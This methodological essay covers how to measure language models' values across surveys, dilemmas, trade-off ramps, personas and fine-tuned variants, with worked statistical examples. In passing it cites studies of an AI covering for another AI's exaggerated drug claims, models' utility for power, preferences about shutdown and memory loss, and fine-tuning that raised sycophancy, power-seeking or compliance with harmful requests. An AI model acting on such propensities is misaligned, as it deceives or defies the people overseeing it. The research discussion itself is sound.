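Han and colleagues started with 104 real questions from conversations with chatbots, posts on Reddit and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. They first asked GPT-4o to write answers expressing particular values, but only 11.25% of these matched the intended value. They then had it write five varied answers to each question with no target value, giving 520 question-answer pairs. Each pair went to about 46 people, who rated how similar the answer was to their own thoughts and also completed the 21-item PVQ. An answer was tagged with a value, such as benevolence, if people who scored higher on that value identified more with the answer, with a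 statistically significant correlation of at least 0.3.

This procedure avoids guessing what an answer expresses, but some tags will arise by chance. With 46 raters, an unrelated answer and value have roughly a 4% chance of correlating beyond ±0.3. About 220 of the 5,200 combinations of answer and value would therefore pass even if no answer were related to any value. Han and colleagues found 549, counting negative correlations. The tags aren't all noise, however. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, the researchers derived the associations from four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest, who did identify more with answers that matched their own questionnaire profiles.

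Han and colleagues had models rate, from 1 to 6, how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. They used three wordings, each with the options in both orders, and centred the results. Although the items are realistic, the ratings are still self-reports, so the method should count as a survey in the matrix.

The later study scored the same items from the models' probabilities, without asking for ratings. For value *c*, the formula is:

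score(*c*) = (1/|*S*<sub>c</sub>|) × Σ<sub>s</sub> [ (1/|*R*<sub>c,s</sub>|) × Σ<sub>r</sub> log P(*r* | *s*) ]

Here *S*<sub>c</sub> is the set of questions with at least one answer tagged for the value, and *R*<sub>c,s</sub> is the set of tagged answers to question *s*. The formula averages the log-probabilities within each question and then across questions, so each question counts equally no matter how many tagged answers it has. Suppose one question has two benevolence answers with log-probabilities of −40 and −50, and another has one with −60. The question averages are −45 and −60, so the benevolence score is −52.5.

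The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of 60 tokens scores about −42 and an answer of 90 tokens about −62. A value can therefore look unimportant to a model because the answers tagged with that value are long. The obvious remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which the researchers did as a check.

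Length matters less when comparing several models' benevolence scores, because the answers are the same for every model. But some models assign higher probabilities to all text, much as some respondents give high ratings to every portrait. Centring removes this difference between models if it is the same for all values.

A model might not write any of the ready-made answers on its own. The researchers ranked the five ready-made answers by probability alongside ten that the model had generated. The most probable ready-made answer had a median rank of 4 out of 15, which gives some reassurance about the top-ranked answers but less about the others. The method also requires access to token probabilities, so the study covers eight open models and no proprietary ones.

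### Dilemmas: labels, win rates and ratings

A model answers a dilemma by choosing an action, and that choice can be scored for values only after someone labels the options. For *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), GPT-4 generated 1,360 everyday dilemmas with two actions each and listed the values behind each action. A model's score on a value is the number of times it selects that value minus the number of times it neglects it, divided by the number of times the value is at stake. If truthfulness is at stake 200 times and the model selects it 120 times, its score is (120 − 80) ÷ 200, or +20%. GPT-4-turbo scored +9.4% on truthfulness and Mixtral-8x7B scored −9.7%.

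A plain win rate, such as 60% for 120 wins out of 200, carries the same information. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of score for cultural orientations, where each item sets one end of an axis against the other. It works less well for ten values, because a value's score depends on which other values it is set against. Benevolence will win more often if the dilemmas mostly set it against power than if they mostly set it against universalism.

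The Bradley-Terry model takes the opposition into account. It gives each value *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> and assumes that:

P(*i* beats *j*) = e<sup>θi</sup> ÷ (e<sup>θi</sup> + e<sup>θj</sup>)

The researcher finds the strengths that best fit all the choices together. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same relationship on a different scale and update after every contest:

expected result for *i* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(Rj − Ri)/400</sup>)

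new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change in ratings. Suppose benevolence has a rating of 1500, achievement has 1600 and K is 32. The expected result for benevolence is 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>0.25</sup>), or 0.36. If the model then tells the consultant to cover for her sick colleague, benevolence gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20.5 points, and achievement loses the same number. If achievement had won as expected, it would have gained only about 11.5 points, and benevolence would have lost the same number.

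*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates Elo ratings for 16 classes of value, such as privacy, truthfulness and care. Its AIRiskDilemmas dataset puts an AI system in difficult situations, such as discovering that another AI has been exaggerating a drug's effects. The paper converts the ratings into ranks, which discards the distances between values. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the contests, even though the dilemmas have no natural order. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses bootstrapped Elo ratings for the same dataset, recalculating them on many random resamples of the contests so that the result depends less on any one order.

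If an action is labeled with the wrong values, no rating formula can correct the error. Chiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the actions in AIRiskDilemmas and asked two people to check 150 dilemmas. They scored how well each value supported its action, and the average was a good 4.25 out of 5. But several values can support the same action. Keeping quiet about the drug, for instance, counts for both collaboration and the protection of sick children. If two values usually appear on the same side, they win and lose together, and we can't determine from their ratings which one mattered.

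Bradley-Terry and Elo also assume that the choices reflect a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open models with two factual tasks, jokes, and dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The same scoring problem applies to Schwartz values, though these tasks don't measure them. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single list of strengths can produce that cycle. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the inconsistencies were too large to be random noise around one ordering, even with the prompt wording and the order of the options held fixed. A mixture of several orderings often predicted the choices better.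 In such cases a value's single rating averages conflicting patterns of choice, which may partly explain a low correlation with the survey.

### Trade-offs: utilities, switch points and exchange rates

Trade-off scores can come from many pairwise choices, as in Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed models two descriptions of the world at a time and asked which the model would prefer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the results. This treats the utility (desirability) of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then:

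P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. With means of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time, since Φ(0.6) is 0.73. If both variances rise to 2, the figure drops to 62%.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied this procedure to GPT-5.1's preferences about teaching, which are again not Schwartz values. He wrote 144 scenarios and presented each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times, five in each order. For each pair, he used the share of choices that went to a scenario as its observed probability. The fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in 92.79% of comparisons.

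Showing each pair in both orders stops a preference for option A from favouring either scenario. But a model that always picks A then gets exactly 50% on every pair, as does an indifferent model. Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as signs of indifference, which may often be right. Reporting how often the answer changed with the order is still useful, because one model may have weak preferences while another may not have compared the options at all.

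These utilities apply to outcomes, not values, so scoring a value takes another step. For power, Mazeika and colleagues rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, then correlated these ratings with the model's utilities. The correlation serves as the model's score for power. The same procedure could work for benevolence, although it would depend on labels, as dilemma scores do. Mazeika and colleagues also describe their main method as measuring stated preferences, because the model only says which hypothetical world it prefers, and calculating utilities from these answers doesn't make them revealed preferences.

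A cost ramp is closer to the example of the aunt's taxi. Its score is the switch point, the level at which the model stops accepting the cost. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used ramps to study outcomes such as shutdown and memory loss, which concern model welfare rather than general values. Models had to collect points while one option carried a stated cost. Hung estimated the switch point with the Spearman-Kärber method, which averages the midpoints between neighbouring cost levels, weighting each midpoint by how many answers switch between those levels.

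Suppose a model sees each taxi fare five times. It pays five times at €10, four times at €20, twice at €30 and never at €40. One-fifth of the switches from paying to not paying happen between €10 and €20, and two-fifths happen in each of the next two intervals. Weighting the midpoint of each interval by its share of the switches gives an estimate of 0.2 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 35, or €27.

If the model still pays at the highest fare, its true switch point is above the tested range, and any exact figure is partly a guess. Hung preferred the Spearman-Kärber method to fitting a logistic curve because it keeps more of these cases. Keeping them is sensible, but the researcher should mark them as "at least €40", since several models may reach that limit for different reasons.

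An exchange rate expresses one good in units of another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated rates by fitting a curve to the utilities of different quantities *N* of each good *X*:

*U*<sub>X</sub>(*N*) = *a*<sub>X</sub> ln(*N*) + *b*<sub>X</sub>

To find the exchange rate, the researcher works out which quantities have equal utility. Suppose the utility of *N* euros is 0.5 ln(*N*) − 1 and the utility of *M* family visits is 0.4 ln(*M*) + 0.6. One visit then has a utility of 0.6, the same as about €25. Ten visits equal about €155, or €15.50 each. The rate changes with quantity unless the two curves have the same slope when plotted against log quantity, so the researcher has to say at what quantity it applies.

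Hung also asked models for exchange rates directly and took the logarithm of each answer, so opposite answers cancel out. If a model answers 2 one time and ½ the next, its average rate is 1.25, but its average log rate is 0, which means an even exchange.

### What has to match before scores are correlated

A low correlation between two methods means little if they measured different things, so the researcher has to define the value first. Schwartz separates benevolence from universalism, but an annotator might put both under "care". Some frameworks can't be translated into each other at all. Didenko and colleagues point out that a position on Schwartz's self-direction does not correspond to any position between sacred and secular values. The researcher has to relabel the items using one set of definitions, not just rename the dataset's columns, or choose instruments that already share definitions,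 as the Value Portrait items and the PVQ do.

Two methods can define a value the same way but cover different ranges of situations. The PVQ averages over a few general statements, whereas a dilemma set may be entirely about laboratories and hospitals. Rankings can also depend on whom the action affects. In AIRiskDilemmas, models ranked privacy an average of 5.9 places higher when the value concerned humans than when it concerned other AIs, but they ranked truthfulness 3.8 places lower. If the survey is about people and the dilemmas are about AIs, a disagreement may only show that the model treats the two differently. Covering the same areas of life with every method would reduce this problem, but nearly identical wording would make the methods too similar.

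The direction of a score is easy to get wrong. In a ranking, 1 is the highest priority, but on the PVQ it is the lowest rating. Chawla and colleagues recorded the person the model chose to *sacrifice* as the winner, so a higher Bradley-Terry score meant less protection. Hung made all the scores run in the same direction and decided in advance to investigate any negative correlation between instruments, because it could be a real disagreement or a sign error.

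By contrast, researchers don't need to match units when they correlate scores for one value across models. Measuring taxi fares in cents, for example, leaves the correlation unchanged. Standardising scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) is useful for averaging unlike scores or dividing up their variance, but the result depends heavily on which mean the researcher subtracts. Standardising benevolence across models keeps the models' order. Hung standardised across outcomes within each combination of model and instrument, which removes any overall difference between models and leaves only each model's profile.

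Centring survey ratings changes them from an absolute scale to a relative one. A model can give every value a high raw rating, but centred ratings and Elo ratings show only how much it favours each value relative to the others. If one model cares more than another about everything, only the raw ratings can show it. Correlating raw ratings with Elo scores therefore compares measures of two different things, so it is usually better to centre the survey ratings first. Schwartz's definition, in which values guide choices through their relative importance, also favours relative scores.

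### How relative scores force negative correlations

A drawback of relative (ipsative) scores is that a model can score higher on one value only by scoring lower on another. This example uses invented ratings for four models on three values, with the original ratings on the left and the centred ratings on the right.

| Model | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Centred benevolence | Centred security | Centred achievement |
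|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | −0.67 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 5 | −0.67 | −0.67 | +1.33 |

In the raw ratings, the correlation between any two values is exactly 0. After centring, each correlation is −0.5. The negative correlations come entirely from requiring each model's three scores to add up to zero, not from any conflict between benevolence and security.

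When centred scores for *k* values vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1 ÷ (*k* − 1). That is −0.5 for three values, −0.11 for ten and −0.07 for the 16 classes in AIRiskDilemmas. Elo ratings have the same property because every point that one value gains comes from another. A correlation of −0.4 between achievement and benevolence in centred scores for three values is therefore not evidence that the two values conflict as Schwartz predicts.

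Scores that sum to zero also affect correlations between methods. If the dilemma scores for three values always sum to zero and have equal variances, survey benevolence's correlations with the three must also sum to zero. If survey benevolence correlates 0.60 with dilemma benevolence (the validity value), its correlations with dilemma security and dilemma achievement must average −0.30. The validity value is much higher than the other two correlations, but part of this apparent discrimination between values comes from the zero-sum constraint. This holds whether the survey scores are raw or centred.

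Measuring all ten values weakens this effect of centring. Researchers can also report absolute scores where the instruments allow it, or compare the results with simulated data in which the values are unrelated before centring. They shouldn't centre three values and then present the negative correlations as a finding.

### Refusals, ties and unusable answers

Some answers can't be scored because the model refuses to rate itself, calls two options equally good, or writes an essay when the researcher needed a single letter. These gaps are rarely random. A cautious model may answer easy dilemmas about birthday parties but refuse those about medical treatment, so the remaining answers describe its values only where little is at stake. The method can also affect how many answers are missing, since a request for an exact price may draw more objections than a request for advice. Hung found that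 the proportion of usable answers depended on both the model and the instrument.

Suppose a model faces ten benevolence dilemmas. It picks the benevolent action five times and the other action once, and refuses four times. Its score depends heavily on how the researcher handles the refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5/6 = 83% | The model would have chosen in the same proportions |
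| Count each as half a win | 7/10 = 70% | A refusal means indifference |
| Count each as a loss | 5/10 = 50% | Declining to choose benevolence is a choice against it |

None of these assumptions is safe for every refusal. If the model had been forced to choose, its score could have been anything from 50% to 90%. Reporting that range gives readers a much better idea of how much is known. When two models' ranges overlap, their order on benevolence is uncertain, even if their scores look precise.

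A real tie is different from a refusal. If the model says that both actions are equally good, half a win is a reasonable score, and Elo treats a draw this way. Chawla and colleagues deal with models that say they are picking at random by adding a probability α of a coin toss to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(*i* beats *j*) = α/2 + (1 − α) × e<sup>θi</sup> ÷ (e<sup>θi</sup> + e<sup>θj</sup>)

With α at 0.3, a value that would otherwise win 80% of the time wins 71%. Accounting for α keeps random picks from being mistaken for weak preferences, but we can't use it to infer what a model would have chosen when it gave no answer.

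Reading the replies helps more than theory in deciding how to handle unusable text. Hung considered recovering answers from the first line of replies that had hit the length limit. In a pilot, however, these replies had strayed from the task rather than just stopping early, so Hung excluded them from the main analysis and included them in a separate check.

When a model has too few usable answers under some method, the researcher can remove it from the analysis. Hung used this approach, called complete-case analysis, because the variance calculation needed a balanced set of scores. Three of the eight models, including Claude, had too many gaps for the main analysis, even though all eight had passed a 50-question screening test. Complete-case analysis keeps the matrix consistent, but its conclusions apply only to models that give enough usable answers under every method, and these may be the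 models for which the methods agree best. The alternative is to calculate each correlation from whichever models have both scores. This uses more of the data, but neighbouring cells in the matrix then describe different groups of models, so a validity value may be higher than the values it is compared with only because a model with many gaps was missing from one of the correlations. Filling the gaps with predictions from the model's other answers avoids this problem, but it assumes that the model would have behaved in the cases it refused as it did elsewhere.

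It is best to report the number of missing answers for every combination of model and method, and to recalculate the matrix under at least two of these rules. If benevolence scores converge across methods when refusals are left out but not when they count as half a win, the convergence depends on an assumption about the missing answers.

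## Choosing the cases: models, personas, fine-tuned variants or values within one model

Every correlation in a multitrait-multimethod matrix is computed across a set of cases, each with a score on both measures. In the invented matrix, the cases were 100 models. Researchers have also used characters that one model plays, altered versions of one model, and the values in a single model's profile. The choice matters because scores from the same survey and dilemmas can correlate almost perfectly across one set of cases and not at all across another.

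| Cases | What a high correlation between survey and dilemmas shows |
|---|---|
| Different models | Models that rate themselves higher on benevolence than other models do also choose it more often |
| Personas given to one model | Characters for whom the model gives high benevolence ratings also make more benevolent choices when the model plays them |
| Fine-tuned or prompted variants of one model | Changes that raise the model's benevolence ratings also raise its share of benevolent choices |
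| Values within one model's profile | The values that the model rates highest are the ones it chooses most often |

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have not agreed on whether a model is an individual, a population or something else. They accept that the answer may vary between studies, but they want researchers to justify it, because researchers can't calibrate a test without first defining its population.

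Repeated runs of one model with one prompt can't serve as the cases. If a researcher runs the survey 300 times and the dilemmas 300 times, nothing links the 17th survey to the 17th set of dilemmas. The runs differ only by chance, so pairing them would give a correlation near zero however good the instruments were. Repetitions help estimate reliability, but a correlation between methods needs cases that differ in some way both methods could detect.

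### Across models

Anyone choosing between chatbots needs correlations across models, because these show whether a test can distinguish more benevolent models from less benevolent ones. They are also the closest equivalent to the human studies that Campbell and Fiske collected. But researchers rarely test many models, and a study with 25 models, such as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, can't estimate a correlation precisely.

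The usual confidence interval converts *r* to Fisher's *z*, a scale on which the error depends only on the number of cases, *n*:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), with standard error 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

For a correlation of 0.50, *z* is 0.549. With 25 models, the standard error is 0.213, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.131 to 0.967. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.75. The two methods could therefore be almost unrelated, or they could agree about as well as people's PVQ scores agree with their own retest.

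Even this interval is too narrow if the models are related, because the formula assumes independent cases. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few pre-trained ones. Models from one developer may also share training data, including the examples that teach them how to describe themselves.

Suppose the 25 models come from five developers, with five models each. Suppose also that 80% of the variance in both the survey scores and the dilemma scores lies between developers, so that models from the same developer score much alike. A rough formula for the effective number of cases is:

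effective *n* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ<sub>survey</sub> × ρ<sub>dilemmas</sub>)

Here *m* is the number of models in each family, and each ρ is the share of that method's variance that lies between families. The result is 25 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 7 independent cases. With that few, the interval around 0.50 runs from −0.41 to 0.91, so the study can't establish that the correlation is positive.

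A single model family can also produce the correlation. If one developer trains its five models to call themselves caring and, separately, to choose the kindest option in a dilemma, they will score high on both measures and may account for most of the agreement in the sample. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with one model per family, or by subtracting each family's average from its models' scores and seeing whether the correlation remains within families. Resampling whole families instead of individual models gives a more realistic confidence interval.

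Larger pools of models are feasible, at least for surveys. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The queries combined a description of a situation with a survey item and a rating scale. With 106 independent models, the interval around a correlation of 0.50 would shrink to between 0.34 and 0.63.

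These models are not independent, though. The paper's table of representative models includes six GPT models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. All six have stimulation as their top value, and all six are closest to the same one of five types of human respondent that the researchers found in the World Values Survey. It would be a mistake to count them as six separate confirmations.

The similarity extends beyond model families. DeepSeek-Chat and Kimi K2 also have stimulation as their top value and match the same human type. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow "value core" instead of reflecting human diversity. Most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Such a narrow range of values would lower correlations across models even with good instruments, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't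 widen it.

However, all the scores come from rating scales. The researchers suggest that training favours the most positively framed human values, but a habit of endorsing positive-sounding survey items could produce the same cluster. The models might differ much more in dilemmas, where every option has a drawback. To find out, a study would have to test the same 106 models with a second method, and this survey alone isn't enough to build a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

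### Across personas

A researcher can create more cases by asking one model to play many characters, or personas. The best-known example, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), measures personality rather than values. It builds a separate matrix for each of 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 under a new title, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge).

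The cases were 1,250 prompts. In each one, the researchers told the model to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short biographies from a dataset of dialogues. One biography mentions mushroom ravioli, a father the speaker has never met and a job in an animal shelter. The researchers combined every biography with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of explaining the rating scale (50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250).

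Under each of these prompts, the model completed two inventories of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items and the Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44. The model's answer to each item was the rating to which it assigned the highest probability. It saw each item in isolation, so consistent scores can't be explained by earlier answers influencing later ones.

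Serapio-García and colleagues required an average correlation of at least 0.60 between the two inventories' scores for the same trait. For discriminant validity, they compared each of these correlations with the correlations between different traits in its row and column, ignoring minus signs, and required an average difference of at least 0.40. This is a stricter version of Campbell and Fiske's second criterion. But the rule uses only correlations between the inventories, so it doesn't test the third criterion, which needs correlations within one inventory.

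These are the average correlations for each model. Some differences don't match the other two columns exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
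| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Six base models | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.29 | −0.24 to 0.01 |

Ten of the 18 models pass the convergence test, and seven of those also pass the discrimination test. (The paper's summary table has slightly lower differences for Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, which would reduce the seven to five.) GPT-3.5 Turbo passes only the convergence test. Its convergence of 0.84 is higher than GPT-4o mini's, but its scores for different traits also correlate at 0.55.

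None of the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, came close to passing. Among instruction-trained models, the larger ones in each family generally did better. This pattern fits the researchers' view that the skills behind instruction-following also help a model emulate a personality. It also fits a more modest reading, that the matrix mainly measures how consistently a model stays in character.

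Treating these results as evidence of validity has two problems. Both inventories are self-reports on a five-point scale, so they count as one method, and the correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between them are closer to reliability than to validity. The questionnaires also used parallel wordings of the instructions, so a wording that made a model more likely to agree with every statement would have raised its scores on both.

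The other problem is that the researchers created the variation themselves. One biography includes the sentence "I'm usually very shy", and another includes a remark that people notice how organised the speaker is. A model that follows its instructions will give the shy character low extraversion scores on any questionnaire. The correlation then shows that scores on the two inventories reflect the same description, but not how extraverted the model is without a biography or whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than Mixtral.

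The sample is also smaller than it looks. Each biography appears 25 times with different wording around it, so the 1,250 prompts describe only 50 characters. For a correlation of 0.50, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.54 with 1,250 independent cases, but 0.26 to 0.68 with 50. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, explaining that they didn't rely on factor analysis because they had duplicated the personas across instructions and the resulting variation was not random enough.

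Researchers who gave models a fixed set of personas defend the design by saying they couldn't have calculated the correlations without it. A single score per model has no variance, and repeated samples from one questionnaire can't be matched with samples from another. Personas provide variance and a way to match the scores, and anyone can reproduce the set. Varying the instructions also tests whether the scores hold up when the wording changes.

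They also address the objection about shared methods, with an experiment on generated text. They wrote new prompts that set one trait at a time to one of nine levels, using phrases such as "a bit introverted" or "extremely" with an adjective. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 profiles. Four of the larger models wrote social media posts for these profiles, and Apply Magic Sauce, a tool trained on people's status updates, estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on humans.

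Comparing the questionnaire with the posts is a much better test than comparing it with a second questionnaire, because the text measure shares neither the items nor the rating scale. But the prompts now stated the trait. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the level in the prompt correlated at about 0.96 with the questionnaire score for that trait and at 0.68 with the estimate from the posts. Even if the questionnaire and the posts had only the prompt in common, they would correlate at roughly 0.96 × 0.68, or 0.65, across the profiles that targeted the trait. The comparison with humans also favors the models, because few people are as extreme as these characters, and a wider range of trait levels raises correlations.

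Personas can still be useful. A company that gives its chatbot a character may want to know whether a questionnaire predicts how that character will write, and this study suggests that it often does. The same design would work for values if the biographies implied different priorities and the second inventory were replaced with dilemmas. Zhang, Tan and colleagues came closer to this design in their study of 75 characters by adding scenarios and open-ended answers. But such a study would test whether a model plays benevolent characters consistently, and a model could do that perfectly without giving benevolence any particular weight in its ordinary answers.

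### Across fine-tuned and prompted variants

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further, usually on a small set of examples. The prompts for a fine-tuned variant don't need to describe the desired trait, so its survey answers and its choices in dilemmas can't agree merely because both prompts name the trait.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, produced variants of three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They studied 24 propensities, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and cooperation. Only a few, such as caring about animals, resemble values. For each propensity they tried to create a variant that showed more of it, in up to four ways:

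- an instruction in the system prompt
- eight example answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge's score as the reward

Hunter and colleagues call these "elicitation techniques", but the techniques change a model rather than measure it. The researchers measured every variant the same way, by asking it open questions about every propensity and having an LLM judge score the answers from 0 to 100.

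They then treated the 73 to 89 variants of each model as a population of individuals and looked for propensities that varied together, using only the 19 with counterparts in human psychology. The propensities fell into three groups. The first combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk and power-seeking. In the second, variants that scored higher on agreeableness and care for the user tended to score lower on punitiveness and spite. The third combined honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. The same groups appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, whereas random data would rarely exceed 0.58.

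Fine-tuned variants provide useful evidence about which traits change together when someone alters a model. For example, training for cooperation also raised compliance with harmful requests. A correlation across independently developed models couldn't show this effect, because models that differ in cooperation also differ in many other ways.

But the correlations depend on how the researchers made the variants. Side effects varied more with the method than with the model. The side effects of fine-tuning one model correlated at 0.71 with those of fine-tuning the other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning on the same model. Hunter and colleagues therefore subtracted each method's average effect before analysing the variants together. Otherwise, two propensities could have correlated simply because fine-tuning raised both and prompting raised neither.

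That subtraction also removes a side effect common to all the variants, which they call drift. Whatever the target, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B tended to move back towards the base model, claiming sentience more, refusing fewer harmful requests and caring less about the user. Equal drift in every variant would have changed the averages but not the correlations, but if some variants drifted further than others, the affected propensities would still be correlated after the subtraction. This is plausible, since variants that changed more in the target propensity also tended to change more in the others.

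The choice of which propensities to target also shapes the population of variants. Hunter and colleagues picked 24 propensities, mostly pushed them upwards, and excluded 24 of 240 attempts because the target barely moved. They acknowledge that the example answers used for training also carried hints of other traits, so a link between two propensities may come from the examples rather than the model. Because an LLM judge scored all the text, the study has many traits but only one method. Giving the same variants a survey and a set of dilemmas would make it a multitrait-multimethod study. The results would describe how each model responds to being changed, since all 80 variants of a model derive from it.

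### Across the values in one profile

A researcher who can test only one model can still correlate its survey profile with its dilemma profile, using the ten values as cases. This shows whether the model's stated priorities match those implied by its choices, which is close to what Schwartz's definition of values requires.

However, ten cases are very few. A correlation across ten values has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and at 0.63 the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.90. Neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle also tend to get similar scores, which makes the effective number of cases smaller. Using his 19 narrower values would lower the threshold to about 0.46 if they were independent, but they overlap even more than the ten do.

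A more serious problem is that most models may rank values in the same order. If nearly every assistant puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, any model's survey profile will agree with any *other* model's dilemma profile. A shared ranking would also help produce the close match between Huang and colleagues' English and Chinese PVQ profiles, even if the questionnaire measured nothing specific to each model.

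The remedy is to subtract each value's average across models from the model's score on that value, separately for each method. Centring instead subtracts the model's own average across values. The example uses invented scores for one model and four values.

| Value | Survey: model | Survey: average | Difference | Dilemmas: model | Dilemmas: average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 5.0 | +0.4 | 85% | 80% | +5 |
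| Security | 3.6 | 4.0 | −0.4 | 65% | 60% | +5 |
| Achievement | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Power | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 15% | 20% | −5 |

The model's survey scores correlate strongly with its own dilemma scores (0.94), but slightly more strongly with the average model's dilemma scores (0.96). The survey therefore predicts a typical model's choices slightly better than this model's own. The two columns of differences correlate at exactly 0. Compared with other models, this one puts more weight on benevolence and achievement in the survey, but on benevolence and security in the dilemmas.

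This disagreement also has little effect on the uncorrected correlation. If the dilemmas had matched the survey perfectly, with differences of +5, −5, +5 and −5, the correlation between the differences would have risen from 0 to 1, but the correlation between the original profiles would have risen only from 0.94 to just under 1.

Subtracting the average leaves only the differences between models. When the models are similar, these differences are small, so random error makes up more of what is left, and the corrected correlation may be low for that reason alone. The average also depends on which models are in the pool. If half of them come from one developer, a model from another developer will look more distinctive than it is.

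A shared ranking may be real. If assistants all prioritise benevolence over power, the subtraction removes an important fact about them, so both correlations are worth reporting. The corrected correlation shows whether the methods agree on how a particular model differs from others. The uncorrected one shows whether they agree on the model's order of priorities, but that agreement could also arise because the benevolence items in both instruments sound more appealing than the power items.

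## Factor models that separate value, method and error

The four criteria don't show how much of a score comes from the value and how much from the method. Factor models estimate these amounts. A factor is an unobserved variable that affects several scores at once. The basic factor model for a multitrait-multimethod matrix gives each score two of them:

score on value *i* by method *k* = λ<sub>V</sub> *V*<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>M</sub> *M*<sub>k</sub> + *E*<sub>ik</sub>

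*V*<sub>i</sub> is a language model's standing on the value, such as benevolence. *M*<sub>k</sub> is the language model's standing on whatever the method adds to all its scores, such as a habit of answering "like me" in surveys. The loadings, λ<sub>V</sub> and λ<sub>M</sub>, are how much the score rises when the value or method factor rises by one standard deviation. *E*<sub>ik</sub> is error, which combines random noise with anything specific to that one score. All scores and factors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

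Suppose every score has a value loading of 0.5 and a method loading of 0.6. If a language model is one standard deviation above average on benevolence but one below average on the survey factor, its expected benevolence rating is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The model is more benevolent than most, but its expected self-rating is slightly below average.

If the value and method factors are unrelated, squaring the loadings gives their shares of the variance. The value accounts for 25%, the method for 36%, and error for the remaining 39%. Suppose also that different values correlate at 0.20 and that the method factors are uncorrelated. The whole matrix then follows:

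| Pair of scores | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same value, different methods | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Different values, same method | (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20) + (0.6 × 0.6) | 0.41 |
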